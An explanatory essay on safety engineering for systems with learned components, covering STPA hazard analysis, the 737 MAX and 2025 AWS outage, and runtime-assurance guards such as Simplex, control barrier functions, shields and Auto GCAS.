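Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats an accident as a case of inadequate control, where control includes anything that keeps a system's behaviour within limits, from a thermostat to a pilot or a regulator. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is used to find how each controller could fail to keep the system within its limits, even when no part has broken. An analyst could apply its four steps to an aircraft like TaxiNet's, assuming a pilot supervises it, as follows.

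The analyst first decides which losses to prevent, such as injury to people and damage to the aircraft, and then names the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment. One of Leveson and Thomas's examples is an aircraft leaving its taxiway or runway. A camera failure is not a hazard in this sense because it is only one possible cause of a hazard, and starting from causes makes it easy to overlook others.

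The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. Here the neural network sends estimates of the aircraft's offset and heading to the steering controller, which sends angles to the nose wheel. The pilot watches and can take over, and air traffic control tells the pilot where to go. Each controller has a process model, the information it holds about whatever it controls. The steering controller's process model is just the network's two estimates.

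Next, the analyst goes through every command and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the steering controller |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No correction while the aircraft drifts towards the edge |
| The controller gives it | A left turn when the aircraft is already too far left |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A correct turn that begins after the aircraft has passed the bend |
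| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A turn that continues after the aircraft is back on the centreline |

In the last step, the analyst looks for scenarios that explain each unsafe command, and for reasons a safe command might not have its intended effect. The controller might turn left because the network's offset is wrong, or because a correct offset arrived late. A correct steering command might do nothing on a wet surface. Or the pilot might take over while the controller keeps steering, so that they work against each other. This last scenario can happen without any part failing, and simulations of only the network and controller would not reveal it.

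The fourth step is also the one that an unexplained component makes harder. Leveson and Thomas insist that an analyst must explain why information might be wrong, because designers can't prevent the problem otherwise. For a wheel-speed sensor, the analyst can list causes such as a wet runway, a processing delay or a broken part. For a neural network, it is easy to write "the offset is wrong" but very hard to list the images that would make it wrong, such as those that include the aircraft's shadow. STPA can therefore establish that the system has to tolerate a false offset, but not when or how often one will occur.

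The evidence that STPA works better than older methods is encouraging but incomplete. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found, plus many they missed, and at lower cost. But they give no counts, and they are the method's leading proponents. A higher count would not prove that STPA is better anyway, because an analyst can lengthen a list by splitting one scenario into five. Their most persuasive evidence comes from systems that had already had an accident the analysts did not know about. In some of these cases, only STPA found the cause.

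Bloomfield and Rushby also cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to two machine-learning systems, one for monitoring drug prescriptions and one for facial recognition in criminal justice. In both, they found hazards nobody had identified, which arose from how people and institutions used the systems.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Sometimes engineers identify a hazard and still misjudge it. The 737 MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s, tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a software function called MCAS that moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose back down. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, MCAS acted in manual flight with the flaps up when either of the two sensors measuring the wing's angle to the air gave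 a high enough reading. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again after five seconds.

On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. On an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March, the difference was 59 degrees, and 157 people died. The sensor readings were wrong, but MCAS responded to them as specified.

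Boeing's analysis did include unwanted activation of MCAS, but classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The classification depended on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it. Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but produced the tail movement directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. A faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews on the accident flights had to deal with all of these at once.

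These assumptions were too weak to justify the classification, though they had some basis. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The assumptions came partly from official guidance, and the NTSB told the FAA that this guidance did not adequately account for how pilots respond.

The hazard was already on the list, so a longer list would not have helped. The analysis was missing the path from the sensor to both MCAS and the other alarms. An analyst following STPA would have had to trace the unwanted command back to its causes, and might then have noticed what else a false reading would do, though this is much easier to see in hindsight. Boeing reviewed the hazard in 2016, when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, and pilots in a simulator again found no reason to change the classification.

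### The October 2025 Amazon outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure in its Northern Virginia region disrupted many of its services for about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the automation that maintained the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these plans. The copies ran independently in separate locations so that the others could continue if one failed.

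The outage began with an unlikely sequence of events:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and then met unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address record and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date, so nothing prevented this.
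4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up and deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come back into force.

This left the record with no addresses and in a state that no Enactor could repair. Each rule was reasonable by itself. Having several Enactors protected the service against the loss of one, but it also let two of them interfere with each other. This is a different problem from identical backups failing together.

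Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but by then the system that managed AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks began failing on new servers whose network settings had not arrived yet. The checks removed working equipment from service until engineers disabled the automatic removals.

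Perrow's description fits this outage well, since the failures spread quickly through connections that even the operators found unfamiliar. But the causes could still be analyzed. STPA's third step requires an analyst to ask what happens if an Enactor applies a plan too late or deletes one that is in use. AWS also responded with ordinary engineering changes, such as fixing the timing fault and limiting how much capacity a failed health check can remove. It is harder to say whether an analyst would have anticipated such a long delay.

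### Limiting interactions by design

Designers can reduce the number of interactions an analyst has to foresee. Twenty parts that can all affect each other form 190 pairs. If a designer splits the parts into four groups of five, with one channel between each pair of groups, there are 40 pairs inside the groups and six channels between them, or 46 interactions in all.

Partitioning puts barriers between the parts of a system. On many modern aircraft computers, the operating system gives each program its own memory and fixed slots of processor time, so a faulty program can't overwrite another program's data or use up its processor time. Decoupling is a broader term for loosening the links between parts so that trouble in one takes longer to reach the others. Air traffic control does this by keeping aircraft spaced apart.

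A third approach is to reduce shared state, meaning data that several parts can change. The Enactors could all overwrite the same address record. A common remedy is to make the check and the update one indivisible step, so no other program can act between them. Another is to let only one program write to the record.

These measures have drawbacks. Dulac and colleagues note that designers often choose tight coupling because it makes a system more capable or efficient, and AWS says that using a single plan for the whole region made capacity much easier to manage.

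Barriers can also have gaps that nobody has noticed. AWS divides its business into regions, so customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But for a time, some customers of its Redshift data service could not run queries in any region, because Redshift relied on an identity service in Northern Virginia.

Barriers between programs also do not prevent interactions through the physical world. Steering and braking software can run in separate partitions and still work against each other, because both act on the same aircraft. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose ventilation system was supposed to clear smoke if a battery malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction in 2013, the unit that powered the ventilation controls also shut down.

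### How complete can a list of hazards be?

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command "provably complete". That claim covers the types but not the situations in which a command would be unsafe, which have no natural limit. The analysis also covers only the controllers and connections that the analyst put in the diagram, and a diagram of the anti-theft device would probably not have included a ferry.

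Bloomfield and Rushby think that interaction failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. A wider boundary helps, but there is always something outside it. Safety measures can also introduce hazards. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system for an aircraft's electronics bay, which creates new hazards if it fails, so the analyst has to start the analysis again. To prove that a list of hazards was complete, an analyst would have to prove that the model behind it left out nothing relevant, which can't be done using the model alone.

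Several kinds of evidence can still raise confidence. Reviewers can check that the analysis is thorough within its own model. For example, if an unsafe command leads to no hazard on the list, a hazard may be missing. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help reviewers find such gaps.

Two teams can also analyse the same system independently, and the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are about 50 in total. The teams found 46 between them, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to see, which is likely when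 the teams have similar training or use the same diagram.

Testing an analysis against accidents that the analysts don't know about is more demanding, because the answer comes from outside the model. Service experience also provides an outside check. Any incident that isn't on the analysis's list is evidence that the analysis missed something, and a long period without such incidents is evidence in its favour, subject to the limits of any track record. Some assurance methods also put a number on the remaining doubt.

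Some protections work even when the list is incomplete. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. Similarly, an aircraft that stops whenever it gets too close to the edge of the pavement has some protection against shadows, hidden markings and causes nobody has thought of, as long as it can reliably detect the edge.

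## Can a simple guard contain a component nobody understands?

An aircraft that stops whenever it gets too close to the edge of the pavement relies on a guard. If the guard works, engineers can prove something about the whole system while knowing almost nothing about the component it guards. This approach, in which safety depends on a guard and a fallback, is called runtime assurance.

The best-known of them is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed with colleagues in the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) gave an early account in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting problem in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof that it is correct, and a fast one that nobody can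 verify. The system tries the fast program first, and lets it rearrange the items in the list but not add, remove or alter any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the system uses the slow one instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

Steering and braking commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's Simplex design instead checks only whether a simple, verified fallback controller could still keep the system safe after the command. An advanced controller that nobody has verified normally runs the system. Switching logic checks its commands and hands control to the fallback before the system can leave the safe envelope, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it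 safe.

The safe envelope excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from practice. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses simpler control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years by then. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller can handle.

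### A vehicle and a wall

A small example shows how a guard can come with a proof. An unexplained controller drives a vehicle straight towards a wall at speed v, with distance d left. The brakes slow the vehicle at a rate a, the engine can accelerate it at no more than b, and the guard checks it every T seconds. The fallback is to brake fully until the vehicle stops, which takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the vehicle is inside the safe envelope when v²/(2a) is at most d.

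A guard that checked only whether the vehicle could stop before the wall from its current speed would brake too late. At 10 m/s, with brakes that slow the vehicle at 5 m/s², stopping takes 10 metres. With 10.5 metres left, the guard would let the controller act for the next 0.2 seconds. If the controller accelerates at 2 m/s², the vehicle covers 2.04 metres in that time and reaches 10.4 m/s. It then needs 10.8 metres to stop but has less than 8.5, so it hits the wall at nearly 5 m/s.

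The guard therefore has to allow for the worst the controller could do before the next check. At full acceleration, the vehicle travels vT + bT²/2 in that time and reaches a speed of v + bT. Stopping from there takes another (v + bT)²/(2a). So the guard lets the controller act only if

vT + bT²/2 + (v + bT)²/(2a) ≤ d

and otherwise applies the brakes until the next check. With the same figures, the three terms are 2, 0.04 and 10.816 metres, so the guard takes over when less than 12.86 metres remain.

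The proof that this works is by induction. It shows that v²/(2a) ≤ d at the first check, and that if this holds at one check it also holds at the next.

1. At the first check, the condition holds because the vehicle starts inside the envelope.
2. If the guard lets the controller act, the vehicle travels at most vT + bT²/2 before the next check. By the guard's inequality, at least (v + bT)²/(2a) is left. The new speed is at most v + bT, so the vehicle can still stop in the distance left.
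3. If the guard brakes and the vehicle is still moving at the next check, its speed has dropped to v − aT and it has travelled vT − aT²/2. The distance left is at least v²/(2a) − vT + aT²/2, which equals (v − aT)²/(2a), exactly what the vehicle needs to stop from its new speed. If it stops before the next check, it does so within v²/(2a), which was no more than d.

The vehicle can't hit the wall between checks either, because in each case it travels no farther than the distance it had to the wall. At worst, it stops just touching the wall, so a real design would add a margin.

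The difference between 10 and 12.86 metres is what the system pays for checking only five times a second.

| Time between checks | Distance at which the guard takes over, at 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0.02 seconds | 10.28 metres |
| 0.2 seconds | 12.86 metres |
| 1 second | 25.4 metres |

The proof does not depend on how the controller works. The controller could be a neural network with two million parameters, a person, or new software installed the night before. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a main attraction of the approach, because verifying the guard gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat the work when the controller changes.

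The proof also does not show that the vehicle will do anything useful. If the controller always accelerates, the vehicle will end up stopped near the wall, and once it is stationary less than 5.6 centimetres away, the guard never releases the brakes.

### What the proof assumes

The proof replaces a question about the controller with several questions about the vehicle and its surroundings. It needs all of these assumptions:

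- The vehicle starts inside the safe envelope, moves only forwards, and stays put once it has stopped.
- The brakes always slow it at a or better.
- Nothing accelerates it by more than b, including a downhill slope.
- The guard's readings of speed and distance are correct, or err on the safe side.
- The guard checks at least every T seconds, and the brakes respond at once.
- The controller cannot block the guard, alter its data or release the brakes.
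- The wall does not move towards the vehicle.
- The guard's own program calculates the inequality correctly, which is a matter for formal verification.

Small violations of the guard's assumptions matter because it waits until nearly the last moment to brake. Suppose the vehicle is 13 metres from a wall, travelling at 10 m/s, and the guard lets the controller act. After 0.2 seconds of full acceleration, the guard brakes, and the vehicle stops 14 centimetres from the wall. If a wet surface reduced the braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the vehicle would hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. If the brakes responded a tenth of a second late, it would hit at about 3 m/s, even without accelerating further during the delay.

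Engineers can allow for such problems if they can put limits on them. The guard would have to take over at 17.6 metres instead of 12.86 to allow for braking as weak as 4 m/s², a delay of up to 0.1 seconds and a distance reading up to half a metre too long. Brakes, clocks and distance sensors are much easier to measure than the behaviour of a neural network on images it has never seen. But the limits have to hold in every condition the vehicle operates in, and widening them makes the guard more restrictive.

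The quality of the controller still matters, because the guard's assumptions must be true every time it intervenes. Suppose the road is too slippery for the assumed braking during one hour in 10,000. If the guard has to intervene once an hour, the vehicle will crash about once in 10,000 hours. If it has to intervene only once in 1,000 hours, the vehicle will crash about once in ten million hours. This calculation holds only if the controller is no more likely to go wrong on slippery roads, but rain can reduce both the tyres' grip and the camera's visibility. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in a system, not as a substitute for some confidence in the controller.

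### Barrier functions and shields

A guard that can only brake fully is unpleasant for passengers and wears the brakes. It may also switch on and off rapidly at its threshold, which engineers call chattering. A control barrier function avoids this by restricting the controller gradually as the system approaches the edge of the envelope.

The method needs a formula h that is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. For the vehicle, h = d − v²/(2a), the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. The guard then requires that h never fall faster than γh, where γ is a constant the designer chooses. Since h may fall only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero, it never becomes negative. If the vehicle accelerates at u, h changes at a rate of −v − vu/a, and rearranging the requirement gives

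u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

At 10 m/s, with γ equal to one per second, the guard imposes no limit until the wall is 24 metres away. At 20 metres it forbids any acceleration, at 15 metres it requires half braking, and at 10 metres it requires full braking. It intervenes earlier and much more gently than the Simplex guard. A larger γ makes it act later and more sharply. When a system can move in several directions, the guard solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the controller's.

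This calculation assumes continuous control, so a computer that checks at intervals again needs a margin. Finding h is a bigger difficulty. For a vehicle and a wall, h is a one-line formula, but Hobbs and colleagues report that the methods for finding such formulas generally do not scale to complex systems and may produce envelopes much smaller than the true one. A guard with too small an envelope is safe but interferes more often than necessary.

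Shields apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A program that must crash to learn that crashing is bad cannot train on a real vehicle. During both training and use, a shield replaces any action that could lead out of the safe envelope with a safe one. Designers commonly divide the situation into a finite number of states and calculate in advance which actions from each state leave a way to stay safe, whatever happens around the system.

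A shield can keep a learner safe without teaching it to act safely. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues trained small neural networks to control a simulated inverted pendulum, using two learning algorithms for a million time steps each. They compared two ways of handling a proposed action from which the fallback controller could not have recovered. In one, the fallback's action replaced it, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network was heavily penalised for the proposed action, and the fallback brought the attempt to a safe end. The team then tested every network from the same 1,000 starting positions, ending a run at the first unrecoverable action. With both algorithms, the networks that had learned from replacements failed in every run, after about 15 steps on average, while the penalised networks completed all 500 steps of every run.

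The task was simple, and a shield can pass penalties on to the component being trained as well as replace its actions, so this result counts against only one way of training with a shield. It does show that a component's good behaviour behind a shield is no evidence that it will behave well without one.

### Giving control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback in a traditional Simplex system stays in control once it has taken over. This suits a laboratory machine that a technician can restart, but a delivery robot that brakes once and then stays stopped can't finish its deliveries. Their Neural Simplex adds a rule for returning control to the network and a way to correct the network while the fallback is in control.

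While the fallback is in charge, the network keeps proposing actions, but the system does not carry them out. A simulator works out where each action would have led, and the network trains on the results, with a penalty for every unrecoverable action. The guard returns control when a simulation shows that the network would not trigger another takeover soon. A simpler version waits until the system is some distance inside the threshold. Both rules also prevent chattering, which is rapid switching between the network and the fallback. The team applied the method to a rover crossing an obstacle field and to an artificial pancreas controller, both of which need the main controller to resume.

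Returning control too early does not make the system unsafe, because the guard would take over again. The safety proof also does not depend on the retraining. If retraining makes the network worse, the guard will intervene more often, but the proof still holds. This separation is attractive for a component that learns in service, as long as the learning cannot change the guard or the fallback.

### A fallback that nobody has verified

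Simplex needs a fallback with a proof that it works throughout the safe envelope. Stopping a car in a straight line is easy to analyse, but steering 15 fast aircraft out of each other's way is not. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the fallback in advance by checking its plans while the system runs. The system always holds one complete plan that it has already checked, and at each step it does the following:

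1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback extends this command into a full plan that ends in a condition the system can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still or flying in circles that do not cross.
3. A checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system keeps the stored plan.
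4. The system carries out the next command in whichever plan it now holds.

The safety proof is again by induction. The system starts with a safe plan and only replaces it with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow. The proof holds even if both the advanced controller and the fallback are wrong, but it requires the checker and its model of the system's motion to be correct.

The vehicle and the wall also fit this scheme. The plan is to accelerate for T seconds and then brake to a stop, and the guard's inequality tests whether that is safe. A guard that sees the proposed command need not assume full acceleration. At 10 m/s and 12.5 metres from the wall, the earlier guard would brake, because the full-acceleration plan requires 12.86 metres. If the controller only proposes to hold speed, the plan requires 12 metres, and the checker can accept it.

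Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the guard never interferes if the controller only gives commands that leave a way to stay safe and if the fallback and checker are as good as possible. They call this transparency. The result is useful because a guard that rejected every command would also count as safe.

In a demonstration, 15 simulated F-16s crossed a circle at the same time, controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. With the networks alone, two aircraft collided. With the checker added, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, and they formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. The result applies to real aircraft only to the extent that the simulated model matches how they fly.

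### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The most convincing in-service evidence comes from a system whose unverified controller is a human pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a tight turn, become disoriented or concentrate on a target for too long. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

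The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path enters a safety buffer above the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. No convenient formula defines the states from which a fighter above mountains can recover safely, so the system checks its current state by simulating a recovery from it.

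Hobbs and colleagues describe a save over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

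The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, and it could not prevent collisions then. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on when they pulled up, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery counts as unintrusive if waiting another 1.5 seconds would have been too late. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time.

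The same priorities mean the guard is sometimes deliberately inactive. It does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can choose smaller safety buffers for low flying, interrupt a recovery or switch the guard off.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, and reports that it is installed on more than 600 aircraft. The head of the company's Israeli business gave the same number of saves when she announced that Israel would install it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the US Navy is also going to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

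These are the manufacturer's figures, but the individual saves are believable, since a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. The figures do not give a failure rate, which would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. A guard that misses 2% of dangerous cases makes such deaths fifty times rarer. This is an excellent result for fighter aircraft, but a learned controller that went wrong once in 1,000 hours would need a guard thousands of times better to meet the strictest civil target.

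### Drones and taxiing aircraft

Engineers can apply this design to a drone by following F3269, a standard that ASTM first approved in 2017. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to any function that has not gone through the normal aviation assurance process, including machine learning and bought-in automotive parts. It surrounds this function with four components that must meet aviation standards. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor watches for problems, a recovery function provides the fallback, and a switch selects which output reaches the aircraft.

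The standard distinguishes the bound that the system must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. For the vehicle, the bound is the wall and the threshold is 12.86 metres. Designers must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. They must also work out the guard's coverage, meaning the conditions in which the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. If the monitor works in 99% of operating conditions and the recovery in 98%, the two together may cover only 97%. The standard prohibits using the system outside that coverage.

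F3269 sets no numerical limit on false alarms and leaves designers to choose an acceptable rate. It also warns against using a guard to make up for a badly designed function. It envisages upgrades to the guarded function after certification with little further approval work, which would save a lot of work for anyone who retrains a network regularly. But the standard describes how to build a guard and does not by itself give permission to fly. When ASTM published it, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions.

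Collins Aerospace used the 2017 edition in a demonstration with a neural network that steered a taxiing aircraft. The company's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes monitors that detect unsafe or unexpected behaviour and switch to a safe alternative. The aim is to keep any surprises left in the network from affecting safety.

Taxiing suits this approach because an aircraft can stop in little room. At 5 metres per second, the speed in the TaxiNet studies, it needs 12.5 metres to stop if it brakes at a gentle 1 m/s². If it is heading 10 degrees away from the centreline and holds that heading, it moves about 2.2 metres sideways while stopping. A guard would have to brake while at least this much pavement remained beside the wheels, plus an allowance for any further turn before the next check. This would turn most of TaxiNet's runway departures into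 unplanned stops, provided the guard got the aircraft's true position from something other than the network.

### When the fallback is not safe

Every guard needs a safe state that the system can reach and remain in. A car can usually stop and a drone can land. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback may be to circle, which is safe only until the fuel runs low. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a spacecraft can move to an orbit that stays clear of its neighbours. One of Sha's examples is a pump that gives painkillers when a patient presses a button, and a guard can refuse an excessive dose. Some systems have no such safe state. Stopping a hospital ventilator, for example, may kill the patient.

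Even a good fallback can be dangerous at the wrong moment. A taxiing aircraft that stops on an active runway blocks the next one to land, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind. Suppose a controller puts a car in real danger once in 10,000 hours, and its guard brakes unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours. Even if the guard catches every real danger, about ten in eleven of its interventions are unnecessary. If one unnecessary stop in a hundred causes a collision, the guard causes one collision in 100,000 hours. It still prevents ten times as many as it causes. But if the controller were dangerous only once in a million hours, the same guard would cause ten collisions for each one it prevented.

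A guard with a false sensor reading can also respond to a danger that does not exist, much as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. Auto GCAS has hardware and software checks against this, since a wrong attitude reading could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground.

Guards on the same system can also interfere with each other. A pull-up that avoids a hillside may put an aircraft in the path of another, and a guard that monitors only terrain would not detect this. The developers of Auto GCAS combined it with a system for avoiding other aircraft, so that a single program can account for both threats before choosing a manoeuvre. Each time hazard analysis identifies another danger, designers face the same choice between separate guards that may interfere and a combined guard that is more complicated and harder to verify.

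Guards work best against dangers that engineers can express as a limit on something measurable, such as distance, height or speed. A simple sensor can measure the distance to a wall. But a guard that brakes for a child about to step out from behind a parked car would first have to recognise the child, which may require another learned component.

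## What if the guard also needs machine learning?

On a city street, a guard needs the positions of pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars, and engineers usually rely on neural networks to detect them. If a network misses a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same network's output will treat the road as clear and let the car drive on. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system "unassuredly guarded", even if engineers have verified every line of the guard's program, because nobody has assured the information the guard receives.

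Unstable detection can be just as dangerous. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own isolated track. Otherwise they have to base the guard on an assumption that is easier to defend than "the network is right".

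### Detecting obstacles without learning

A car doesn't need to identify an object to avoid hitting it. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) build a guard on this idea in *Perception Simplex*. They looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, and in each the automated system had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it. Their guard needs only the distance to each obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross. When the learned driving software misses an obstacle that the car could hit, the guard brakes.

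The guard uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. On a flat road, neighbouring beams in a vertical stack hit the ground at the same height, so a line between the points they hit is level. If the upper beam hits an upright surface, the line tilts. The guard's algorithm treats a point as part of an obstacle if the tilt changes by more than 10 degrees. Nobody trained this algorithm, so the team could use geometry to work out which obstacles it must detect. At distance x, it detects any obstacle at least ax + b high, where a and b depend on the lidar and its settings.

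This guaranteed detection distance sets a speed limit. If the car brakes at rate a after a delay L, it can stop within distance D as long as

v²/(2a) + vL ≤ D.

In the team's simulation, the lidar had a range of 100 metres, but the guarantee for the back of an ordinary car, 0.75 metres high, extended only to about 21 metres. With braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit was a speed of 17.7 m/s, or about 64 km/h. The team then hid a stationary car from the driving software. At starting speeds below the limit, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked from the first instant.

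The guarantee assumes that the obstacle is stationary or moving away, that it is wide enough for a beam to hit, and that its surface reflects the beam. It also depends on how clear the air is. By the team's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range tenfold, which would lower the speed limit to about 12 m/s, and dense fog cuts the range a hundredfold, to one metre. The lowest beam in the simulation reached the ground 3.9 metres away, so there would be no guarantee in dense fog.

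Bansal and colleagues also ran the algorithm on recordings from Waymo's cars, using 16 clear-weather scenes with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 possible misses. The team inspected these by hand, concluded that none was a real miss, and attributed most of them to inaccurate labels. Even if the 7,565 detections were independent, they would support an upper bound of only about 4 × 10⁻⁴ on the chance of missing an obstacle, and many of the images show the same objects moments apart. The case for this guard therefore depends mainly on the geometry.

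### Letting the guard use the learned component

A guard that detects obstacles but not lanes will brake too often, because it can't tell whether a parked car is in the way or safely to the side. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) lets the guard use the lane markings that the learned software has detected. The guard brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything farther away.

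Safety standards normally forbid a guard to use unverified outputs, because one fault could then defeat both the component and its guard. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee against missed obstacles survives under these conditions:

- The borrowed output comes from a function that neither feeds the obstacle detector nor uses its results.
- The borrowed output is correct.
- The original conditions still hold, including working sensors, stationary obstacles and a speed below the limit.

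The guard is not allowed to use output from an earlier stage that feeds the obstacle detector, since a single fault there could make both miss the same obstacle. The proof does not cover using output from later stages, which would create a loop.

The requirement for correct lane detection deserves more concern than the team gives it. They compare it to the assumption that the brakes work, and point out that a car needs correct lane detection anyway. But lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, so one bad image could make both fail. The original guard would still brake for the missed obstacle, while the new one might place it in the wrong lane and let the car continue. By the team's own formulas, if every fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each path open to it, the chance of a system failure is 75% with no guard, 62.5% with the new guard and 50% with the original.

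In simulation, with an undetected obstacle in the next lane, the original guard let the car finish its route in one run out of ten, and the new guard in seven. The unguarded software finished all ten, and took about 10.5 seconds instead of 15. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unguarded car crashed every time, and either guard stopped the car every time. Ten runs are enough to suggest that the new guard interferes less, but we can learn little about safety from them.

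The guard can also tell the driving software where the missed obstacle is, so that the software can plan a new route. In a separate simulation, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs.

### Other sensors and narrower conditions

Designers can also add a second learned system with different sensors or training. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, imagine a car whose main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency system would detect an unidentified obstruction at close range and brake hard. A second learned system could notice the object earlier and change lanes. The emergency system still provides the safety guarantee, and the second learned system only has to make hard braking rare, so modest confidence in it is enough. Relying on the second learned system for safety assumes that the two learned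 systems seldom fail on the same scene, which is doubtful because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret.

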